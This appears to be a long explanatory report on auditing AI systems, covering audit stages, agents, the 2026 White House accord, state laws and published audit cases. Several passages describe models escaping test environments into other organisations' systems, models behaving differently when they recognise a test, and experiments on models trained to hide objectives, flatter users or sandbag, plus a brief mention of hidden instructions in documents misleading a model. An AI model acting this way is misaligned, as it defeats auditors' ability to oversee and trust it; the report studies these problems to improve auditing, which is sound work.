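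Publishing an audit's limits takes little effort and directly addresses false assurance, but only if the limits accompany the result whenever it is cited. The lender could advertise its loan system as "independently audited" and leave out the exception on fairness, so its contract with the auditors should forbid it from citing the conclusion without the exception.

None of these remedies forces a company to act on a bad result. To do that, the law has to allow a system to be used only if its result is acceptable. New York requires an independent auditor but no particular result. The AI Act will require credit-scoring systems to meet its standards, but will let providers judge whether their own systems comply.

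## How do the stages change for general-purpose models and agents?

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and firms can build it into many products. An agent is a system in which such a model does a task by choosing its own actions, for example searching files, running code or sending messages. The usual sequence of stages suits a model like the lender's, which does one job for one owner. Audits of general-purpose models and agents need the same stages, but several organisations have to divide the stages between them, and the results go out of date faster.

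### Where the usual sequence breaks down

| The usual sequence relies on | What changes | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| One intended use | The developer cannot list every use | Each firm that builds a product has to do its own scoping |
| Access to the training data | The developer may not disclose them | Auditors cannot search them for test questions or personal records |
| One frozen version | New versions arrive every few months | Results expire quickly |
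| Behaviour that depends mainly on the model | An agent's tools and permissions are outside the model | Auditors have to examine what the agent is able to do |
| The same behaviour in tests and in use | The model may recognise a test | Passing a test is weaker evidence |

The lack of a specific purpose causes the most trouble, because auditors normally use a system's purpose to determine the harms, the criteria and the access they need. A language model that misreads 2% of documents might be good enough to index old newsletters but far too unreliable to read prescriptions, and its developer can't know which job a customer has in mind. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also reports little agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

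Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models therefore tend to scope audits by a model's dangers instead of its uses. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, people commonly group catastrophic risks into weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. This scope is reasonable for a developer, but it leaves out nearly everything a lender needs to know.

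### Developer, model and application

According to Davis and colleagues, Mökander and colleagues divide the audit of a generative AI system into three layers: the developer's governance, the model, and each application that a firm builds with the model. Auditors can reuse some of the evidence from one layer in the next.

| Layer | What auditors examine | What the next layer can inherit | What it has to establish itself |
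|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data sourcing, security, decisions about who gets the model | Some confidence in the developer's records and version numbers | How any particular model behaves |
| Model | Dangerous abilities, memorised data, resistance to manipulation | Results for the same version and settings | Accuracy and fairness on the firm's own cases |
| Application | Instructions, filters, tools, permissions, staff, effects on people | Nothing further, as this is the system people meet | |

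A firm can rely on a model's test result only if it uses the same version with the same settings, and only if the tests covered the conditions its product will meet. Bad results carry over to the product more reliably than good ones. If the developer's auditors found that instructions hidden in a document could mislead the model, the lender should assume that its own product has this weakness until it has shown that something in the product blocks it. Even if the auditors found no such weakness, the lender still has to test its product with its own documents.

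Davis and colleagues note that firms building on a general-purpose model often cannot see the developer's evidence about it and have to judge inherited risks from how their own product behaves. In one audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what the company and its auditors could examine. The EU AI Act is also unclear about how much a firm can modify a model before the firm takes on legal duties of its own.

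There is little research on how these layers connect. Davis and colleagues found only 58 publications to review among 4,259 documents. Of these, 65.5% proposed a method instead of applying one, and only 29.3% dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. The review also cites a finding by Rismani and colleagues that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

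The review counted published measures rather than audits, and one good test of a whole system may be as useful as dozens of model metrics. Its searches also ended in November 2024, so it misses most recent work on agents. But the imbalance is too large for either limitation to account for it. Examining the model alone also misses some risks. The Argentine financial firm Belo lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts, and it could appeal only through an online form. An auditor of the application could have asked beforehand what would happen if the supplier withdrew the model.

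### Adding an agent to the loan system

Suppose the lender adds an agent built on a rented language model. The agent reads each applicant's payslips, enters the income into the loan system and writes to applicants whose documents are missing. The repaired system approved 480 of the 800 held-out applicants in group A and 100 of the 200 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.83. Now suppose the agent misreads a payslip format that is more common in group B and understates the incomes, so the system refuses eight group B applicants it had approved. Group B's approval rate falls to 46% and the ratio to 0.77, below the required 0.80.

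The loan model and its thresholds have not changed, and the language model may have passed every test its developer ran. The fault appears only when auditors run the two together on real documents. The robustness test would not have caught it, because that test changed incomes by only 5%, while an agent that mistakes a fortnight's pay for a month's will understate income by about half.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), assuming errors are independent and the agent never corrects them. Auditors should therefore test complete tasks as well as single steps.

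Before testing behaviour, auditors should list every tool and permission the agent has. If the lender's agent has no way to change a decision threshold, they don't need to test whether it would. Removing a permission is also better protection than a good test result, which covers only the situations the auditors tried.

This works only if the restriction holds, and several such restrictions have failed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Auditors must therefore check that the test environment is sealed before they run any test of what an agent does. A badly built test of an agent can harm people who have nothing to do with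 the audit, rather than just produce a wrong number as it would for the loan model.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment from August 2026 that gives reason to doubt this. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically when the person asking seemed to work at an AI company.

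Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so auditors can't detect the effect just by reading the reasoning.

If a model can recognize tests, running more of the same kind does not help, because even hundreds without a failure show only how rarely it fails during testing.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes that auditors train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether the model is in a test or in ordinary use. If the probe consistently does better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently during tests. This result is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove misconduct, because a model can register the difference without acting on it. The method also requires access to the model's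 internals.

Auditors could instead examine real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objects that sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and they disagree partly about timing. Samples of real use come too late to inform the first release, but auditors can compare them with the earlier test results. A large difference would be a reason to distrust those tests in the next audit.

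### Experiments with hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how well auditors find concealed problems by planting one in a model and checking whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it and to conceal that objective. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. One technique from this work is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may bring out things it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

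Three out of four is encouraging but imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The game also included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often such teams raise false alarms. A team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got around the last problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is more generous than a real audit would be. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

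| What the auditing agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from Petri, a tool that runs automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus raw text for the model to continue | about 35% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

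The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals helped with the easiest models to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with tougher training against confession, they did slightly worse than conversation alone. How the researchers had trained a model mattered at least as much as the tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

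The Petri result suggests that auditors should explore a model themselves before they read the output of a standard tool. Agents with Petri's summaries were better than agents without them at finding models that agreed with users' mistakes (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17) but worse at finding models that withheld information to protect animals (37, compared with 60). Those that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. However, the experiment tested only whether having the summaries helped, not when to read them, and human auditors may be harder to distract.

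*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with a more worrying result. It concerned sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits. A second team of three or four people had a combined 160 hours to tell them apart using test transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' internals. They classified one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by calling every model harmless.

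These auditors had enough access, so their result seems to conflict with the success of simple questioning in *AuditBench*. The results probably differ because the two experiments hid different behaviors. An auditor who asks the right question can see flattery in a model's ordinary replies. But a model that underperforms looks the same as a weaker model, and no single answer reveals the difference.

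Taylor and colleagues did find that training each sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Auditors measuring a model's capabilities should therefore do this brief training first, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The evidence comes from one team and a handful of models deliberately trained to underperform, and the method might not work on a model that underperforms strategically without having been trained to.

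### Keeping up with new versions

Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. A yearly audit would therefore examine one major release in three. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that periodic audits based on documents cannot keep pace with agents, which may act unpredictably, use many tools and exist only briefly. They compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks, including the one by Raji and colleagues, and found that these lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require.

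The alternative proposed by Lupo and colleagues borrows from computer security, where firms moved from occasional checklists to constant monitoring. Software would break each claim about a system into small checks, draw evidence from logs and test tools, mark each check as passed or failed, and combine the results, first for the system and then for the organisation. Their account of the problem is more convincing than their evidence for the solution. They rated their own framework as ready on a benchmark they designed, and their practical example covers only one product, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

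Continuous checks also cover only what somebody has already thought to check. A lender could run them on every new version of its agent and run open-ended searches only on a fixed schedule or after a major change. A similar new offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC is already on sale. It combines a standard security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter, as Desai (2026) described in *Schellman CEO* in November 2026.

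### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls cover models' abilities and alignment, and are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

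The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
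| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to hold a board committee review of compliance |

No date is set for finishing an audit, so the board committees could hold their first reviews before any auditor has reported. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "committed" to the standards but will only "aim" to hold those meetings by the deadline.

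The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors might apply. This does no harm if testing waits for the standards, and it gives auditors time to arrange access. But a company could write standards its controls already meet, or ask its new auditors to help write the standards and then judge the result. Publishing the standards before testing starts would reduce the first risk, and keeping the auditors out of the drafting would remove the second.

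The scope of the audits is also unclear. An auditor could conclude that a company's controls work by reading its procedures and a sample of its records, without testing a model. As Desai points out, the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

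### State laws

Several American states have gone further than the federal government. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publication. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them.

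California has started by setting rules for auditors, and CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to do this. Senate Bill 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), sets up a process for deciding how independent organisations should verify that AI systems comply with state law. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and only those on it may offer or carry out AI audits. In Illinois, by contrast, auditors may have to start work before their profession has agreed what a rigorous frontier audit involves.

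Virginia is still studying outside verification. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on it, and required the commission to consider licensing auditors only if it favoured a verification framework. The Transparency Coalition describes the law more strongly, as an instruction to recommend licensing. A bill on outside verification of developers' compliance, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), went to committee in July.

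### Internal audit teams

Unlike a safety team, an internal audit team reports directly to the board and checks other people's work, including the safety team's. Large companies have had such teams for decades. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three levels at which a team could work.

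| Level | Examples | How fast the evidence goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, reliability of filters | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, decisions to release, who can overrule them | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest an order. Auditors can examine governance first and reuse the findings for several releases, then check the surrounding systems, and test the model as close to release as possible. Testing the model late leaves little time for repairs when the pressure to launch is greatest. An early trial of the model, followed by a shorter final test of the release version, would reduce this problem.

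The company can staff the team itself, hire a firm to do everything, or combine a permanent head of audit with outside specialists. The paper favours combinations because the permanent staff can handle the most sensitive information while the outsiders add credibility. However, an internal team can't replace an outside auditor because it works for the company it judges, even if it reports to the board.

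### Auditors chosen and paid by the developer

Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. The best argument for this is practical, since developers control access to their models, can bind a hired firm to secrecy, and can sign a contract this month, whereas a licensing system would take years. Companies also hire their own financial auditors. Supporters point out that an auditor has a reputation to lose, and the Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron.

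That example supports the critics at least as well. Andersen had a great reputation to protect and still approved the accounts. Its collapse came too late for anyone who had relied on them. With frontier models, an auditor's mistake might be harder to trace back to it, which would weaken the deterrent further.

A developer can also influence an audit without asking anyone to lie, by choosing the most lenient firm, agreeing a narrow scope, or letting the auditor hope for more work. Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system.

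Closer access can make evaluators less independent. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but warned in Krywko's article that evaluators who share an office and social events with staff will find them harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

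They also distrust the company's right to remove passages from the published findings. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Edwards still expects these decisions to be political and commercial. Letting someone outside the company rule on disputed deletions would address much of this objection.

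Auditors have to be paid, and developers have the money. The bigger problem is the developer's control over who does the audit, what they examine and what the public can read. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself, so that developers would pay for audits without choosing who does them. The new payment models that Brundage and colleagues want would serve the same purpose. Until such a system exists, developers could at least publish the auditor's name, the audit's scope and any other business they have with the auditor before the work begins, when nobody knows whether the result will be good.

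## What have completed audits shown?

Few audits are public in enough detail to follow from scoping to retest. Most of these come from researchers testing an audit procedure, often on their own system or a partner's. They are poor evidence of how often AI systems fail, but they show where problems arise in the stages of an audit.

### A hip-fracture detector

Up to one in ten patients with a suspected hip fracture gets no diagnosis from the first X-ray. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a model they had built to help emergency departments with this problem. They adapted the procedure of Raji and colleagues and, as developers, had access to everything.

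During scoping, the auditors wrote down what should happen when the model detects a fracture (the hospital admits the patient for orthopaedic care) and the intended benefit (earlier surgery and fewer unnecessary scans). They excluded hips with metal implants, which were 27% of the hips in the hospital's X-rays, so the audit provides no evidence about those patients.

In *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), the auditors then ranked the possible failures by scoring each one from 1 to 4 for severity and from 1 to 4 for frequency. Safety engineers often add a third score for how easily someone would notice the failure in time. The auditors left it out because hospital staff could not easily notice most of these failures, so nearly all of them would have had the same score.

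The first test compared the model with five radiologists on 400 X-rays, half of which showed fractures. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The second test used 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the decision threshold chosen in Adelaide the model found only 75% of the fractures, down from 95.5%. An auditor who reported only the AUC would have missed this drop, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

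With a much lower threshold, the model found 97.4% of the Stanford fractures and wrongly flagged about 12% of the healthy hips. The researchers chose that threshold using the same 81 X-rays, so it needs testing on new patients, just as the lender's new threshold needs testing on new applicants.

In the third set of tests, the auditors compared groups they had defined in advance by age, sex and type of fracture, and found nothing alarming. A radiologist then looked at each of the model's errors on the 400 X-rays. Several involved abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease, so the team labelled every such case. The model was wrong about three of the six, compared with 2.5% of all cases. The 95% interval for three out of six runs from about 12% to 88%, and the team examined this group only because it had noticed errors there. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore present the high error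 rate as a possible problem to investigate, not a statistical finding.

The planned comparisons would have missed this problem, and nobody could have reviewed the errors before running the model. This is good evidence for choosing later tests based on early results, although it comes from one small audit.

The auditors proposed setting a new threshold at each hospital and, if monitoring confirmed the problem with abnormal bones, excluding those patients. They did not report repairing or retesting the system, and said their next step would be a randomised trial. They could not compare racial or ethnic groups because they had no data on race or ethnicity.

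### A hiring tool that passed

The company pymetrics sells a hiring tool in which applicants play short games. A model compares their play with that of the employer's successful staff. In 2020 Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined one claim, that the company releases only models that satisfy the four-fifths rule for sex and for race or ethnicity (*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*).

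The auditors agreed beforehand not to question this choice of measure and not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. They had unusually good access. They could read the source code and internal documents, and they received files from seven client projects, one of them with its full data. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, so the code and data never left the company's control.

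They asked five questions:

1. Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly? It did.
2. Do the models use demographic data as an input? They did not.
3. Could a dishonest client get a biased model past the checks by supplying manipulated data? The auditors tried and failed.
4. Are there safeguards against human error? Two data scientists have to complete a checklist before any model's release.
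5. Does the treatment of missing data distort the fairness check? It affected groups differently, but not enough to change the results.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had listed, and nothing needed to be repaired or retested. If they had found a fault, pymetrics would have had 30 days to correct it before the auditors discussed it in public.

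Largely because of its scope, this audit could show an employer that the fairness check works as described, but not that the tool finds good employees. A model that chose applicants at random would, in the long run, select the same share of every group and satisfy the four-fifths rule. The company requires its models to reach a minimum level of predictive performance, but the auditors did not assess whether that level was high enough.

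The auditors took several steps to protect their independence. Pymetrics paid the whole fee in advance, as a grant to their university, and they did not tell the company which tests they planned. They also published the contract and the budget. But they had to assume that pymetrics had given them the code it really used, though they checked this by watching an employee train and release a model. At the company's request, they removed the section on model training from the public report. They noted the removal there and referred readers to a less detailed account in a later paper, which they wrote jointly with pymetrics. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early audits of hiring systems, concludes that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

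### Pilots that stopped before testing

Benbouzid and colleagues tried their procedure on two systems and went no further than documents and interviews in either. The first was the tool that recommends settings for a safety component. The auditors excluded its data because other teams had already examined the data pipeline. They then worked through questions about the remaining steps with the product owner, the lead developer and the lead designer.

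The auditors made no recommendations on privacy. On transparency, they noted that the tool's screen did not show how uncertain its recommendations were, and they suggested an experiment to see whether engineers trusted the tool too much. The tool normally lists its best recommendation first, so if engineers still picked the first item after someone had secretly shuffled the list, they were probably not checking it. On robustness, the auditors asked the developers to document what performance would be acceptable in different conditions. The tool was close to going on sale, but without this documentation a robustness test would have had no criterion for judging its results.

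The second pilot examined the vision system of GARMI, a humanoid robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises. The system reads the patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. GARMI was still a research project, and its data and models were not yet available. The auditors therefore identified what the team should document, asked it to demonstrate compliance with privacy law, and postponed fairness to a later round. They couldn't have tested fairness without data, but they could have set the criterion for it, because a system that recognises pain less reliably in some faces would let the exercise continue when it should stop.

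The first pilot came too late to recover some of the development data, and the second took place before there was much to inspect. An audit done at only one point in development is likely to have one of these problems.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* also reports two pilots of its method, one on a tool for tagging business documents, which a private company had already withdrawn, and one on a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. Two researchers interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second. They did not collect data, performance results or documentation, so they could test only the half of the method that scores process, not the half meant to score outcomes.

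The interviews still revealed problems that a test of either model would have missed. One manager said the company had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. The tool's developers had not consulted the intended users properly, and the users disliked the result. In the housing project, one user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the project, and some interviewees struggled to remember early decisions. The researchers did not interview anyone who needed housing.

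They conclude that if an organisation can afford only one assessment, an early one may be the most valuable, because it would have reduced the money spent on the tagging tool before it failed. This is plausible but untested. The company's leaders pushed the project forward despite little evidence that it was feasible, so they might have ignored an early warning too.

### Dutch government algorithms

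Public auditors can choose which systems to examine. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, describes how the Netherlands Court of Audit asked ministries and agencies for the algorithms they used and received dozens. To try out its new audit framework, the court picked three that had a large effect on citizens. The three ranged from simple decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition.

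The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, general computer controls such as access rights, and ethics. The part on the model and data was the hardest to write. In the trial, the auditors learned that an algorithm is rarely separate from the systems around it, since different people use several algorithms at different points in one process. They therefore recommend teams with mixed skills. In their published account, they assess the framework more than the three algorithms.

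The court then audited nine government algorithms in 2022. Three met all its basic requirements. The problems with the other six included poor control over an algorithm's performance or effects, possible bias, and weak protection against unauthorised access. An auditor that chooses its own subjects reports less favourable results than researchers whose partners volunteered, though nine algorithms are too few to represent a whole government.

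### A frontier audit without a veto

In 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its *Frontier Risk Report*. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, and none of them could require approval of the report before publication. These terms were better than those the outside researchers had when they investigated OpenAI's escaped agents.

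METR still left out some supporting context, and its report does not mark each omission. Readers therefore can't tell which conclusions have evidence missing, whereas the pymetrics report at least shows where the gap is.

Another possible arrangement is an exit clause, which lets a developer stop publication after seeing the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that such a clause could persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them hide bad results and disclose only that a review took place. This would bias the public record. If ten companies accepted audits and the three with the worst results used the clause, the public would see only the seven more favorable reports.

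### New York's hiring audits

New York City's law could have produced hundreds of comparable audits, because it requires employers to publish an audit summary every year. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these summaries. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the legal definition. Outsiders cannot check that decision because they don't know which tools the employer uses. The tools in the 18 published reports probably have better impact ratios than hiring tools in general, since an employer with a poor ratio has more reason to decide that the law does not apply.

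For their 2024 paper *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed people working under the law and found that auditors also faced serious practical and cultural obstacles to obtaining data from employers and from the companies that build the tools. Although the calculation the law requires is simple, auditors have no legal power to make anyone provide the data for it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforces the law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. Most of the difference must therefore come from how each group checked. The city also relied mainly on complaints, which are a weak safeguard when applicants may not know that a model has scored them.

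### Whether developers respond

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines what AI companies did about problems that outsiders found. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

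| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met the study's test for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

86% of the significant findings had no adequate response on the public record. A response counted as adequate only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly attributed it to the finding. Companies sometimes fix faults quietly or without crediting whoever found them, so the share they ignored is probably lower than 86%, and the figure is better evidence of gaps in the public record than of inaction.

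The 25 public responses do not prove that the evaluations caused the changes, because a company may already have known about a problem. A response could also count even if no outsider had checked that it worked. The researchers documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

Outside evaluations are also a minority of the published evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

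An older case is much better evidence that an audit can change a system. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found that all three made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies released new versions, which Raji and Buolamwini tested for their 2019 paper *Actionable Auditing*, along with two services that had not been in the first audit.

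| Service | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos, in the last two rows, serve as a rough control group. Their error rates were about as high as those of the first three companies had been before the audit, which suggests that the whole industry had not been improving anyway. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier. The retest also used the same photographs as the first audit, so the companies may have tuned their models to that kind of picture. New photographs would have been a stricter test.

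### The stages most often missing

Seven of these cases have enough detail to compare.

| Case | Inspected data or code | Tested behaviour | Repair | Outside retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-fracture detector | Yes | Yes | Proposed | No |
| pymetrics | Yes | Yes | None needed | No |
| Safety-component tool | No, documents only | No | Recommended | No |
| GARMI's vision system | No, documents only | No | Recommended | No |
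| Document-tagging tool | No, interviews only | No | None, already withdrawn | No |
| Housing tool | No, interviews only | No | None reported | No |
| Face-analysis services | No | Yes | New versions | Yes |

Repair and retesting are the stages most often missing. Someone outside the company retested a repaired system in only one of the seven cases. The auditors in that case had no inside access and didn't need it, because anyone could buy the services and send them photographs again. Auditors who depend on the auditee's permission may not be able to return once their report is finished, so they should secure the right to retest in the original agreement.

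Agreed pass marks are almost as rare. Only the pymetrics auditors judged a system against a numerical threshold set before they began. Liu and colleagues say their ranking of risks is not meant to show whether a system is acceptable. Most of these audits would count as evaluations under the definition that requires an audit to have stated criteria. None of the seven included a privacy attack, even though two of the systems analysed medical images or patients' faces.

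Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate for audits in general. Commercial firms may retest more often than researchers do, since a client who pays for a repair may want proof that it worked, but the firms rarely publish the results.

None of these studies compared two audit orders on the same system. The hip-fracture auditors might have found the problem with abnormal bones just as quickly if they had skipped the planned comparisons and gone straight to the model's errors. A proper comparison would need a separate team for each order, because a team that has already audited a system knows where its faults are.
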